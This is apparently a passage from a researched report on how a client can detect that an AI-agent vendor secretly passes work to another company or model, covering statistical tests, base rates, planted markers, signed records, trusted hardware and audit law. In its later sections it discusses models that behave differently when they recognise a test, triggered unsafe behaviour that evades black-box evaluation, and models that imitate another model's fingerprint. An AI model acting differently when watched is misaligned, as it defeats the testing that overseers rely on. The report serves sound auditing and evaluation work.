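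Suppose again that 2% of the reference's answers and 30% of the substitute's are untypical. Each untypical answer multiplies the stake by 30/2 = 15, and each typical one by 70/98 = 0.71. Two untypical answers and seven typical ones turn $1 into about $21, and the client raises the alarm.

Zhang and colleagues tried a test of this kind in simulations of IRIS. When 30% of requests went to another model, the test raised the alarm after an average of 28 queries if that model was a smaller or larger one from the same family, and 68 if it was quite different. It caught more than 99% of both kinds of substitution. When the two sources differed only in their randomness setting, it raised the alarm in about 1% of runs within 200 queries. A low alarm rate is desirable in that case because a vendor may adjust the setting for ordinary reasons.

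None of these corrections helps if the reference is out of date. Fang and colleagues stored reference answers for 16 models in March 2026 and kept re-testing the same endpoints, all of which still matched after seven weeks. By the ninth week, one of Alibaba's Qwen models differed from its stored answers 7.8% of the time, up from 1.7%, and the researchers saw the same shift on the official service. In September they re-tested 11 of the endpoints and found that GLM-5's mismatch rate had risen from 4.2% to 16.5%. A client still using the March answers would have flagged a vendor that honestly served GLM-5, and running more queries would have increased the client's confidence in that false alarm.

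The number of tests can also grow quickly when software runs them. *IMMACULATE* (2026) describes an auditing scheme based on verifiable computation, which lets a provider prove what its machines ran. The scheme has an estimated false positive rate of at most one in 100,000 per request and would audit about 3,000 requests a day. If one flagged request were enough to accuse a provider, an honest provider could have up to a 3% chance of being wrongly accused each day, and up to a 59% chance over a month.

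### Combining several clues

A client will often have several weak clues instead of one strong one. It can combine them with likelihood ratios. A likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing some evidence if the vendor passed the work on, divided by the probability of seeing it if the vendor did the work in-house. The client multiplies its initial odds by this ratio:

odds after = odds before × P(evidence | passed on) / P(evidence | in-house)

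With 50 vendors that sub-delegate and 950 that don't, the initial odds that a vendor sub-delegates are 1 to 19. A flag from the test above multiplies those odds by 90/7, or about 12.9, which makes them 12.9 to 19, the same 40% probability as before.

Suppose the heat-pump vendor's reports now take longer to arrive, the token counts on its bills have fallen, and its style has changed. Each clue appears with 60% of vendors that pass on work and 13.5% of those that don't, a ratio of 4.4. Multiplying the three ratios gives 88, which raises the odds from 1:19 to 88:19. The chance that the vendor passed on work then appears to be 82%.

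Multiplying the clues' likelihood ratios is correct only if the clues are independent within each group of vendors. They may not be, because an upgrade to a new model can change speed, token use and style at once. *Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026) multiplies likelihood ratios across queries under the same independence condition.

Suppose 10% of honest vendors have recently upgraded. Each clue appears with 90% of these vendors and with 5% of the other honest ones, which still makes 13.5% overall. The chance that an honest vendor shows all three clues is then

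0.10 × 0.9³ + 0.90 × 0.05³ = 7.3%

If the clues are independent among vendors that pass on work, 0.6³ = 21.6% of those vendors show all three. The true ratio is then 21.6/7.3, or about 3, and the chance that the vendor passed on work is 13%. Even if every vendor that passed on work and showed one clue also showed the other two, the ratio would be about 8 and the chance 30%.

The client would therefore learn more by finding out whether the vendor has upgraded than by collecting a fourth clue that an upgrade could also explain. If checking the release notes and asking the vendor directly reduced the chance of an upgrade from 10% to 1%, the same three clues would have a ratio of about 29, and the chance that the vendor had passed the work on would be about 60%.

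Release notes may not be enough, because unannounced changes seem to be common. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists safety updates, cost savings and infrastructure changes as reasons why providers modify models, often without notice. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), researchers recorded models' next-token probabilities at 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes at 29 of the endpoints (15%). All but three were in openly released models, which a customer might expect to stay the same. The researchers had no record of the real changes, so they counted only large shifts and asked some of the providers for confirmation.

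### Innocent explanations and how to check them

A client also has to consider ordinary causes other than an upgrade. Cai and colleagues point out that a busy provider may send some requests to a less heavily loaded variant of the same model. Fang and colleagues accessed Claude Sonnet 4.6 through five routes, and IRIS rejected only Amazon's, although all five offered the same model.

| Evidence | Innocent explanations | Check that would help |
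|---|---|---|
| Slower answers | Busy servers, longer reasoning, an expired cache | Send similar tasks at the same hours to another service that uses the claimed model, and see whether it slows down too |
| Unusual token counts | A new system prompt, a different tokenizer, notes reused from an earlier job | Send messages of several lengths to see whether the excess is fixed, and ask for an itemised bill |
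| A low price | Cached input, a bulk discount, a promotion | Recalculate the cost with cached prices, and see whether the price lasts beyond the introductory period |
| A different style | A model upgrade, new instructions, another randomness setting, other serving software | Collect fresh reference answers on the same day, under several sets of instructions and from more than one host |
| Different tool choices | Renamed tools, a harness that retries failed calls | Run the reference in the same harness with the same tools |
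| Unexpected wrong answers | A mistake on a web page, an instruction to round figures, an old reference | Search for the mistake online and put the questions to the reference again |
| Two kinds of answer | Load balancing, internal helper agents, two hosts for one model | Compare the dates of each kind with busy periods and known updates, and test each host separately |
| A visit from an unknown address | A link scanner, a search crawler, a rented cloud machine | Add a link that the task gives no reason to open, and ask the vendor which addresses it uses |
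| A planted number in the report | A leak at the client, a stored copy of the page | Plant a second number in the same place without giving the vendor its address |

An instruction to round figures can cause a false alarm. When Fang and colleagues told an honest endpoint to give approximate answers, its mismatch rate on their factual questions rose to 20%, and it failed their audit. A market research vendor might have such an instruction in its system prompt.

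Many of the checks require the vendor's help, and a dishonest vendor can lie. But an honest vendor can often clear itself easily, for example by giving an upgrade date that matches when its reports changed. A match is more convincing if the client asks for the date before revealing when it noticed the change.

### Subcontracting by garment factories

Researchers have studied undisclosed subcontracting in at least one industry, clothing manufacturing, using data that showed which orders had been subcontracted. *Can Brands Claim Ignorance?* (Caro, Lane and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2021) analysed 32,477 orders that 226 factories, mostly in Asia, delivered to 30 buyers between October 2013 and May 2014. The data came from a middleman that matches clothing brands with factories. For 36.4% of the orders, the factory had, without telling the buyer, sent the work to another factory that was not on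 the middleman's approved list.

Of the 226 factories, 128 never subcontracted an order in this way, 26 subcontracted every order, and 72 subcontracted some. After subcontracting one order, a factory was about 31 percentage points more likely to subcontract the next.

Caro and colleagues then tested how well a simple statistical model could predict which orders a factory would subcontract. They fitted it to earlier orders and tried it on later ones, repeating this with the data split at four different points.

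| Information used | Accuracy | Orders wrongly flagged | Subcontracted orders missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (always predict "not subcontracted") | 48–62% | 0% | 100% |
| Details of the order, such as its price, size and deadline | 51–67% | 5–18% | 68–79% |
| Details of the order and the factory's record | 82–85% | 8–28% | 8–30% |
| Details of the order and whether the previous one went out | 92–94% | 5–8% | 8–9% |

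Predictions based on the details of an order, the closest equivalent to what the heat-pump client sees, were hardly more accurate than always predicting that the factory would do the work itself. Most of the accuracy came from data on what the factory had done before. For new suppliers, where the model had no such data, Caro and colleagues used facts such as size and country to predict whether a factory would ever subcontract, and were right 63% to 80% of the time.

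Some plausible clues turned out to be weak or wrong. A price 25% below the factory's usual level raised the likelihood of subcontracting by only 3.3 percentage points, from 36.4% to 39.7%, which is an increase of about 15% in the odds. Short deadlines made subcontracting less likely, although they might be expected to force a factory to seek help. Caro and colleagues think this is because orders with long deadlines tend to be for basic clothes that small, informal factories can make.

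The error rates also changed over time, even with reliable records. When the model included the factory's past, the share of in-house orders it wrongly flagged ranged from 8% (fitted to the first fifth of the orders) to 28% (fitted to the first four-fifths). The researchers attribute much of the variation to seasonal peaks in workload, which they could not model with only eight months of data.

When the researchers fitted the model to the first 60% of the orders, it wrongly flagged 16% of the later in-house orders and missed 13% of the later subcontracted ones. About 80% of its flags were correct because 43% of those later orders were subcontracted. If the error rates were the same but only 5% of orders were subcontracted, about 22% of its flags would be correct.

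### The missing cases for AI agents

Caro and colleagues could measure this because the middleman's employees inspected every order during production, and a factory that had subcontracted an order always told the inspector where to go. After the Rana Plaza factory collapse in Bangladesh killed 1,129 people in April 2013, the middleman began to record these locations. It did not tell the factories about the records or penalise them, so they had little reason to start hiding the practice.

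No comparable set of cases exists for AI agents. Researchers would need many jobs that a vendor is known to have passed on, and many that it is known to have done itself. A client can't send an inspector to where the heat-pump research happens, and if it cancels the contracts of vendors that admit to using others, vendors will stop admitting it. Caro and colleagues cite a theoretical study which found that stricter auditing can lead a supplier to try harder to hide what it does.

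A recent dispute might provide some positive cases. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described misuse of its Claude models. According to Dellinger's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot AI Over Anthropic's Claims* (2026), Anthropic accused two Chinese developers, Moonshot and DeepSeek, of sending it their users' messages. It alleged that Moonshot sent over 23 million from May to July and that DeepSeek sent 12.1 million in two weeks of July. The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* reported that China's internet regulator was investigating both companies.

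Jayaprakash, writing for Reuters, reported the allegation that the two companies passed live customer conversations through Claude and trained on its responses. If the allegation is correct, Anthropic could use its records to identify which conversations the companies sent and when. But because the alleged purpose was to collect training data, the allegation does not establish that users received Claude's answers. If users received answers from the company's own model while a copy of the conversation went to Claude, the response time, style and mistakes might have revealed no sign of this. The accusation also came from Anthropic, which received the messages, rather than from a customer who had tested the service.

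### Why laboratory error rates do not carry over

Researchers create their own test cases in place of real ones. To imitate a provider that diverts some requests, *SLICE* (2026) mixes real answers from two models in chosen proportions, as Zhang and colleagues did for IRIS. The researchers collected 28,000 answers per model to each of two prompts, and the two models' answers barely overlapped, so a single answer was strong evidence of which model had produced it. Such mixtures are a good way to check the mathematics, but they don't show how often a test would catch a real vendor. That depends on which substitutes vendors choose, how they rewrite the results and how often they pass on work, all of which the experimenter has fixed.

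False positive rates depend just as much on the set-up. IRIS had an average rate of 1.7% in its developers' main experiment, but when Fang and colleagues ran the published code on 16 unchanged models, it rejected four of them. LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of trials in the audit of resellers, but failed to match five of the same 16 models to themselves. Both tests may be capable of better results, because Fang and colleagues were promoting a rival method and had to adapt the others to their task. Even so, a client has no good reason to expect a false positive rate of 1.7% or 3% when testing its own vendor.

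Detection rates also vary between studies. Gao and colleagues reported a median power of 77.4% for Model Equality Testing against compressed or watermarked versions of five models. When Cai and colleagues applied the test to compressed versions of smaller models, its power stayed below 20% and was usually close to 5%, the rate at which it would flag an unchanged model.

A test may show no false alarms only because it was run a small number of times. Fang and colleagues' audit rejected none of the 16 unchanged models, and none of 28 more in September. With no errors in 44 trials, the actual false positive rate could still be as high as 6.6% at the 95% confidence level. That is close to the 7% rate in the first example, where most of the flagged vendors were honest.

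Without reliable error rates, the results of a field audit are hard to interpret. Fang and colleagues flagged 12 of 42 resellers' endpoints, or 29%. If their audit makes no errors, 29% of the endpoints differed from the claimed model. If it wrongly flags 20% of honest resellers and catches all the others, only about 11% of the endpoints differed. Both percentages measure how often the model was different, not how often sub-delegation occurred.

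### A study that would measure the error rate

A useful study would recruit vendors under a promise of anonymity. For each order, researchers would randomly assign the vendor's agent either to do all the work itself or to delegate some or all of it. They would vary the share delegated, from a single piece to the whole task, and include sub-delegates that run the same model as the vendor's agent. They would use a gateway, like the one that revealed Claude Code's calls to a second model, to record the vendor's outgoing requests, and would check suppliers' invoices for work that bypassed it.

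The vendors would otherwise work as usual, upgrading models, changing prompts and handling busy hours, and would keep a dated list of these changes. A separate team would act as the clients and see only the reports, delivery times, bills and visits to its own web pages. It would set its thresholds using one group of vendors, then give its verdicts on another group before seeing the records.

The number of vendors would matter more than the number of orders, because a thousand orders from one vendor share a prompt, harness and habits. To show with 95% confidence that the false positive rate is below 1%, the team would have to test about 300 vendors that did all their work in-house and flag none of them. Testing another 100 vendors that passed on work would measure a detection rate of around 90% to within about 6 percentage points.

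Volunteers may behave differently from vendors with something to hide, so the researchers would also need a random sample of ordinary commercial vendors. They would have to inspect the records of vendors that passed the test as well as those that failed, to find sub-delegation the test missed. This takes many inspections when sub-delegation is rare. In the first example, about 889 vendors pass the test and five of them sub-delegate, so inspecting 100 of those that passed would find about half a case on average. The researchers would also have to count refusals separately, since a vendor that hides its suppliers is probably less willing to open its records.

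Such a study would cost about $3.5 million, for 236 reports from each of 300 honest vendors at $50 per report. It might also be hard to find enough vendors, since the AI Agent Index, which set out to document the most prominent agents, covered only 30.

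## What can this evidence establish, and what can it never show?

A client that knows a test's error rates exactly must still work out what a positive result is evidence of. Changed answers, a different model and a broken contract are separate findings, and a client that has shown one can easily believe it has shown another.

### Six claims

The table lists six claims that the manufacturer might want to make about the heat-pump vendor, from the weakest to the strongest.

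| Claim | Evidence it needs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's behaviour changed | Old and new answers to similar tasks | Whether an upgrade, a new prompt or a hand-off caused the change |
| The behaviour differs from the claimed model's | Answers from a trusted reference in the same harness | Whether the vendor uses another model or only other settings |
| The behaviour matches a particular other model | References for many models, and a test that can reject all of them | Who ran the model |
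| A third party handled the client's data | A planted marker or outside record that connects the data to a company | What the company did with the data |
| The vendor passed the task on | The vendor's request to the company, an itemised invoice or a record that both companies signed | Whether the client had agreed |
| The vendor did so without permission | The contract, any later consent and any list of approved suppliers | What the client can do about it |

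A client does not have to prove these claims in order. A planted marker can show that a third party handled the data even if the client does not know which model was involved. A vendor can pass on part of a task without revealing any of the client's data. For example, a request for Polish heat pump sales since 2020 does not mention a product launch. Conversely, a backup company may store the launch plans without doing any of the research.

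The first two claims are only about behaviour. *AgentProv* describes a rejection by its own test as "not proof of model substitution or provider misconduct", because the way a provider sets up a model can also affect which tools the model chooses. Passing the test does not prove the model's identity either, since no method based only on a model's behaviour can prove which model is running.

A client who wants to name the other model needs a test that can also return no match. In its basic form, the method of Yan and colleagues always picks the best match on its list, so it would name a model even if the right one were missing. *Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (2026) describes a stricter protocol for identifying models that developers release for preview without a name. The auditor makes predictions before the answer is known and may decline to name a model. In the main case, the developer later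 revealed the model, and the researchers compared token counts again. The counts differed by 75 tokens on all four pairs of test messages, as one would expect if both versions used the same tokenizer and one had a fixed hidden prompt. Few clients get such confirmation. Researchers have also shown that one model can imitate another's fingerprint, so a match is not conclusive.

The output cannot show whether the vendor had permission to subcontract. Suppose two manufacturers order the same report, and the vendor sends both orders to the second company. One manufacturer's contract allows subcontractors and the other's forbids them, so the vendor has broken only one contract. But because both manufacturers receive the same report, after the same delay and with the same invoice, any test of what they received must give the same result for both.

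Even with full records, whether an action was permitted can depend on what counts as approval. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives an invented example in which a firm states that a person approves every external email its agent sends. A user confirms one email in the agent's chat window, and the agent sends it. The firm's policy requires an approval on its authorisation server, and there is none for this email. Sending it therefore violates the policy, although the user may well have wanted it sent. Similarly, a manager at the heat pump company might have told the vendor in a chat to "use whoever you need", and the contract would determine whether that counts as consent.

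Zhao argues that a claim about an agent must specify four things before anyone can check it: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records that would settle the claim and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. "We do our own research" specifies none of them. An auditor could check a claim such as "For every report delivered in March, the vendor sent no part of the order to any company outside Annex B, according to the network host's traffic records and the vendor's supplier invoices." If the records show one genuine exception, they contradict the claim. They support it only if they cover every relevant action and contain no exception. Otherwise, the verdict is "undecidable". Zhao leaves chains of delegating agents to future work, but the same reasoning applies to them.

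### A limit on every test

No possible test, including those not yet invented, can completely remove a client's uncertainty.

Let P be the distribution of what the client observes when the vendor does the work in-house, and Q the distribution when the vendor passes it on. The observations can include the text, the delivery time, the bill and the client's own server logs. The total variation distance between P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities that they assign to the same set of observations:

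TV(P, Q) = max |P(A) − Q(A)|

Here A can be any set of possible observations. The distance is 0 if the two cases look exactly alike and 1 if no observation could come from both.

To design a test, the client chooses A, the set of observations that will make it raise the alarm. The false positive rate is then P(A), and the false negative rate is 1 − Q(A). Their sum is 1 − [Q(A) − P(A)], and the part in brackets cannot be larger than the total variation distance. Therefore:

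false positive rate + false negative rate ≥ 1 − TV(P, Q)

For example, the test that flagged reports arriving after 18 minutes had a false positive rate of 5% and a false negative rate of 40%. These add up to 0.45, so the total variation distance (TV) must have been at least 0.55. In *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Srivastava (2026) states the same limit as an error probability. If the two cases are equally likely beforehand, even the best test is wrong with probability (1 − TV)/2.

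More tasks help, but Srivastava also proves a limit on how much. Suppose the distance is 0.05 for a single task. In-house tasks can then be paired with passed-on tasks so that 95% of the pairs look identical. With 20 independent tasks, all 20 pairs look identical with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36, and no test can tell them apart when they do. The false positive and false negative rates therefore add up to at least 0.36. If the client accepts a 5% false positive rate, it will miss at least 31% of real cases.

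Some kinds of evidence reach this limit and others fall far short of it. Suppose a planted number appears in 5% of passed-on reports and never in an in-house one. After 20 reports, the client has no false positives and misses 36% of real cases, which is as good as any test could do. An added delay of 1.9 seconds also gives a distance of 0.05 per task when task times have a standard deviation of 15 seconds. But after 20 tasks, the false positive and false negative rates would add up to at least 78%, even if the client knew the vendor's average in-house time exactly. To get a 5% false positive rate and a 20% false negative rate, a client needs at least 28 tasks with any evidence at this distance, and about 390 with the delay.

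If the distance is zero, 0.95 becomes 1 in this calculation, and the error rates add up to at least 1 however many tasks the client sends. The test is then no better than ignoring the reports and picking vendors at random. If it flags 5% of vendors that do the work in-house, it will also flag 5% of those that pass it on, and miss the other 95%.

Suppose the vendor and the second company run the same model with the same tools, harness and instructions. Suppose also that the vendor forwards each order unchanged, charges a flat price and delivers every report exactly twenty minutes after the order. Then P and Q are the same, unless the client has planted a marker or can see some other outside record. The nine OpenAI models that *AgentProv* tested through a reseller came close to this case. The test found no difference in their tool choices, but that doesn't prove the distance between P and Q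 was exactly zero, and the test ignored response times.

Detection is usually harder than the formula suggests, because P is not a single distribution. An honest vendor might have upgraded its model, changed its prompt or added an internal helper agent. If the client wants a low false positive rate for all honest vendors, detection depends on the distance between Q and the most similar honest set-up. That distance could be zero if an honest vendor's internal helper runs the second company's model in the same way.

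If the vendor's model treats research notes the same way whoever wrote them, rewriting can't increase the distance, so the finished reports will be no easier to tell apart than the notes were. If the distance is zero, ten thousand more reports of the same kind would leave it at zero, but the client might raise it to nearly one by observing something new, such as a planted marker or suppliers' invoices.

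### Where theorems about black-box testing apply

Srivastava's results about distance are general facts about probability, so they apply directly to sub-delegation. The paper's main theorems need more care to apply, because they concern AI models that behave unsafely only when given a trigger that is rare in testing but common in use. One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car that its developers rarely tested in snow but whose owner lives where it snows all winter.

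A vendor that passes on only large orders presents a similar problem if the client tests it with small ones. If one test task in 100 is large enough for the vendor to pass on, there is a 74% chance that a set of 30 includes none, and the client would need about 300 to have a 95% chance of including at least one. Now suppose all the client's real orders are large, and the vendor is equally likely to pass on all of them or none. Srivastava's bound then implies that any estimate of the share passed on from the 30 test tasks will be wrong by at least 18 percentage points on average.

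However, the client, unlike Srivastava's tester, can avoid this problem because it chooses both the test tasks and the real orders. It can use real orders as its tests, so the trigger will be as common in testing as in use. The theorems also assume that the tester sees only outputs, so they do not apply to a client that can inspect invoices. One of them further assumes that the model's deployers have secret information that the tester lacks, which is not obviously true when the client supplies the work.

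Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, asks whether tests can show that a model is aligned, meaning that it reliably follows the norms its developers intended. If two models behave identically in every test but differently elsewhere, a developer can't tell from the tests which one it has. Santos-Grueiro says this limit is not universal, because it depends on the model being able to behave differently when it is tested. The same reasoning applies to a vendor that recognises test tasks and does only those in-house.

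Santos-Grueiro also shows that such a model can behave differently in tests only to the extent that it can distinguish them from ordinary use, which gives the client a good reason to make test tasks look like real orders. Unlike alignment, which is a disposition that a model might never reveal, sub-delegation is an event. If the vendor sent the research to the second company, a request crossed a network and somebody probably issued an invoice, even if the report shows no sign of it.

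Mishra and Sharad's theorem is about which instruction an action served, so it doesn't show that a hidden supplier is undetectable. But they also point out that if the logs don't record delegation explicitly, a task that nobody delegated looks the same as one whose delegation record is missing.

### Signed records

Records from inside the companies can establish some facts that outputs can't. In the scheme from *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, each signature covers a hash of the output (a short code that changes if anyone alters it). The agent never holds the signing key. When one company's agent passes a task to another company's, both companies sign a record of the hand-off. If the heat-pump vendor used this scheme openly, the client could verify that the second company had released the research notes and that the vendor had authorised that company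 to do the research.

The scheme adds little delay. In a test with A2A and a small language model, all 30 tasks passed the check and took 813 ms on average, compared with 771 ms without records. The companies in this test were separate programs on one computer, so it did not show whether real competitors would agree to sign each other's records.

Both companies sign because otherwise a thief with the second company's stolen key could claim that any other company had given the second company work. The vendor's signature therefore protects it from a false claim that it delegated a task. A client that suspects a secret supplier has the opposite problem, because its vendor may have delegated without creating a record.

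Each record also states its position in the chain, so nobody can remove an earlier link unnoticed. But if the vendor sends the research to the second company outside the scheme, it can give the client a record that omits the hand-off. Every signature will still be valid and the positions will be consistent. If the companies' software and keys are sound, a signed record proves that the hand-offs it lists took place, but it cannot by itself prove that there were no others.

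Zhao proves a general version of this. If the audited party writes the records and can leave out an action, valid signatures cannot establish that the records are complete. In the email example, the agent's signed log passes every check and lists three emails, but the mail gateway, which the agent doesn't control, recorded four. *Notarized Agents* (2026) describes the same weakness in public logs of signed receipts. An operator that returns only ten of twenty receipts will pass every check on those ten. The client could download the whole log or query several independent logs, but neither would reveal a hand-off if nobody made a receipt for it.

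To notice an omission, an auditor needs something to compare the records with. *ClaimReceipt* (2026) uses a set of records that the audited party commits to in advance. If the heat-pump vendor committed to signed records for the research, the writing and the final check, a missing research record would be obvious. But the vendor could still hide a supplier by labelling the research as its own.

Records written by another party are more useful. *Hearsay* (2026) examined 16 agent frameworks and found that in all of them, only the harness recorded its own work. Zhao cites an experiment from the same project in which researchers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into such records. Checking the harness's own log, in which each entry included a hash of the previous one, flagged none of them, while comparing it with a log kept outside the harness flagged all 28.

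For the vendor, an outside log might be its network host's record of outgoing traffic. This could reveal requests that the vendor's own log omits, although the host may know only the address they went to. It would still miss an employee who emails the research brief to the second company from a phone. The log supports a claim that the work was done in-house only if it covers every way the vendor could pass the work on.

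### Trusted hardware and proofs of computation

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor that even the machine's owner can't normally read or alter. According to *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026), phones already use these environments for fingerprint and face recognition, and cloud companies rent them out. The environments allow remote attestation, in which the processor signs a report containing a hash of the program it loaded. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), the client then checks that the signature leads back to the processor's manufacturer, that the hash matches a program the client trusts, and that the report includes a random number the client has just sent, so that the vendor can't reuse an old report.

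When Cai and colleagues ran a small Llama model in such an environment, it produced 15% fewer tokens per second for a single user and 3% fewer with 64 requests at once. The first token took 9% to 16% longer to arrive. These slowdowns are small enough for many services. However, the provider has to offer attestation, and the client has to trust the hardware manufacturer instead of the provider.

Attestation, unlike signed records, could provide evidence that a program did not send data elsewhere. If an auditor has read the approved program and found that it can connect only to three listed addresses, a valid report is good evidence that this program sent the launch plans nowhere else, provided that the program and the hardware have no security flaws. But the vendor could buy the research from the second company first and load it into the program as "market data", so the client would have to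 check where the program's inputs came from as well as its code. If the attestation covers only the model rather than the whole agent, the report shows which model ran but not who wrote the prompt.

Cryptographic proofs can also show which model computed an answer, without special hardware, but they have been very slow. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) cite a system that takes about 15 minutes to prove one computation by a model with up to 13 billion parameters. In their own method, the server commits to all the intermediate values, and the client checks a few along random paths from the output back to the input. This takes milliseconds, but it is designed to catch only a model that behaves substantially differently from the right one. It also reveals some information about the model, which makers of closed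 models may not accept.

A proof would not reveal a hand-off either, because the second company could run the advertised model and produce a valid proof for the vendor to forward.

### Audit rights and duties to disclose

A client with a contractual right to audit can look for the second company directly. Financial auditors check whether a company's books are complete by starting from outside evidence, such as supplier confirmations, and looking for matching entries. An auditor of the heat-pump vendor could likewise check supplier invoices, bank payments and the network host's traffic records against the vendor's log. The vendor would need to explain any payment to the second company that had no logged hand-off.

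Zhao advises buyers to ask before signing who writes each record and whether they or their auditor can obtain it. If the vendor promises "tamper-proof logs", the buyer should ask which record the agent does not write. The auditor and the vendor should also agree on the decision rule before anyone looks at the evidence. An audit can still miss a supplier that the vendor pays through another company or exchanges favours with.

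Some clients have legal rights to this information. Under Article 28 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company that handles personal data on another organisation's behalf, called a processor, may not engage another processor without that organisation's written authorisation. If the authorisation is general, the processor must announce each planned addition or replacement so that the organisation can object. The processor must also allow audits, and it remains liable if the other processor fails to protect the data.

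The GDPR's rule is closer to the loose definition of sub-delegation than to the strict one. A hosting company that stores personal data for the vendor counts as a processor even if it does none of the research.

Financial firms have further protection under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). When an IT service supports a critical or important function, such as a bank's payments, the contract must state whether the provider may subcontract the service and on what conditions. Under supplementary rules from 2025, the provider must give notice of material changes to its subcontracting. The firm can end the contract if the provider makes such a change despite the firm's objection, or subcontracts the service without permission. A bank would probably not have these rights when buying an occasional market report.

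The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically, and for many of them this requirement starts in December 2027. As Zhao points out, the Act does not specify which records would settle a particular claim.

Disclosure duties make outside evidence much more useful by giving the client a list to check it against. Suppose a planted marker shows that the second company handled a file of customer names. Without a list, the client knows only that another company was involved. If the vendor had to list every processor and left this one out, the client has strong evidence that the vendor broke its duty. The list does not show which companies worked on a particular report. A vendor that ignores the duty will also leave processors off the list, but the client can use a false list against the vendor as a written statement.

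### Acting on a result

How strong the evidence needs to be depends on what the client intends to do. If an action costs C in any case and saves B only if the vendor passed on the work, it is worth taking when the probability that the vendor did so is above C/B. Suppose a secret hand-off would cost the manufacturer $30,000. If asking the vendor about it costs $200 and would prevent the loss, asking is worthwhile at any probability above 0.7%. Switching to another vendor for $20,000 is worthwhile only above 67%. When sub-delegation is rare, a flag from a fairly good test may mean a probability of only 40%, which justifies asking but not switching.

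A positive result from a test of timing, style or tool choices therefore justifies further checks. The client can look into innocent explanations and use its audit right if it has one. Meanwhile, it can leave sensitive details out of new orders, which takes little effort and is easy to reverse. If it writes to the vendor, it should describe only what it has found, such as "your agent's answers differ from those of the model you advertise".

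A hit on a planted marker justifies stronger action. The client should save its server logs and a copy of the page, then ask the vendor which companies worked on the order before revealing what it found. As with Reddit's test post, a hit may not identify which company fetched the information. If it was clearly the second company, the client can check the contract and any list of approved suppliers. If these required consent and the client never gave it, the client has grounds to demand an explanation and an audit, and probably to send a formal notice of breach. To end the contract or go to court, it would also need evidence of what the second company did, unless sharing the data was itself a breach.

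A negative result justifies a statement about what the test found and what it could have detected. For example, the client might write that 236 queries in March showed no sign of a second model, and that the test would have detected 80% of vendors that diverted a tenth of such queries. That is a reasonable basis for continuing the same kind of work, but not for sending the vendor more sensitive data or dropping the audit clause from the next contract. The manufacturer also can't promise its own customers that no other company sees their data. Outputs alone cannot settle whether the vendor did all the research in-house.
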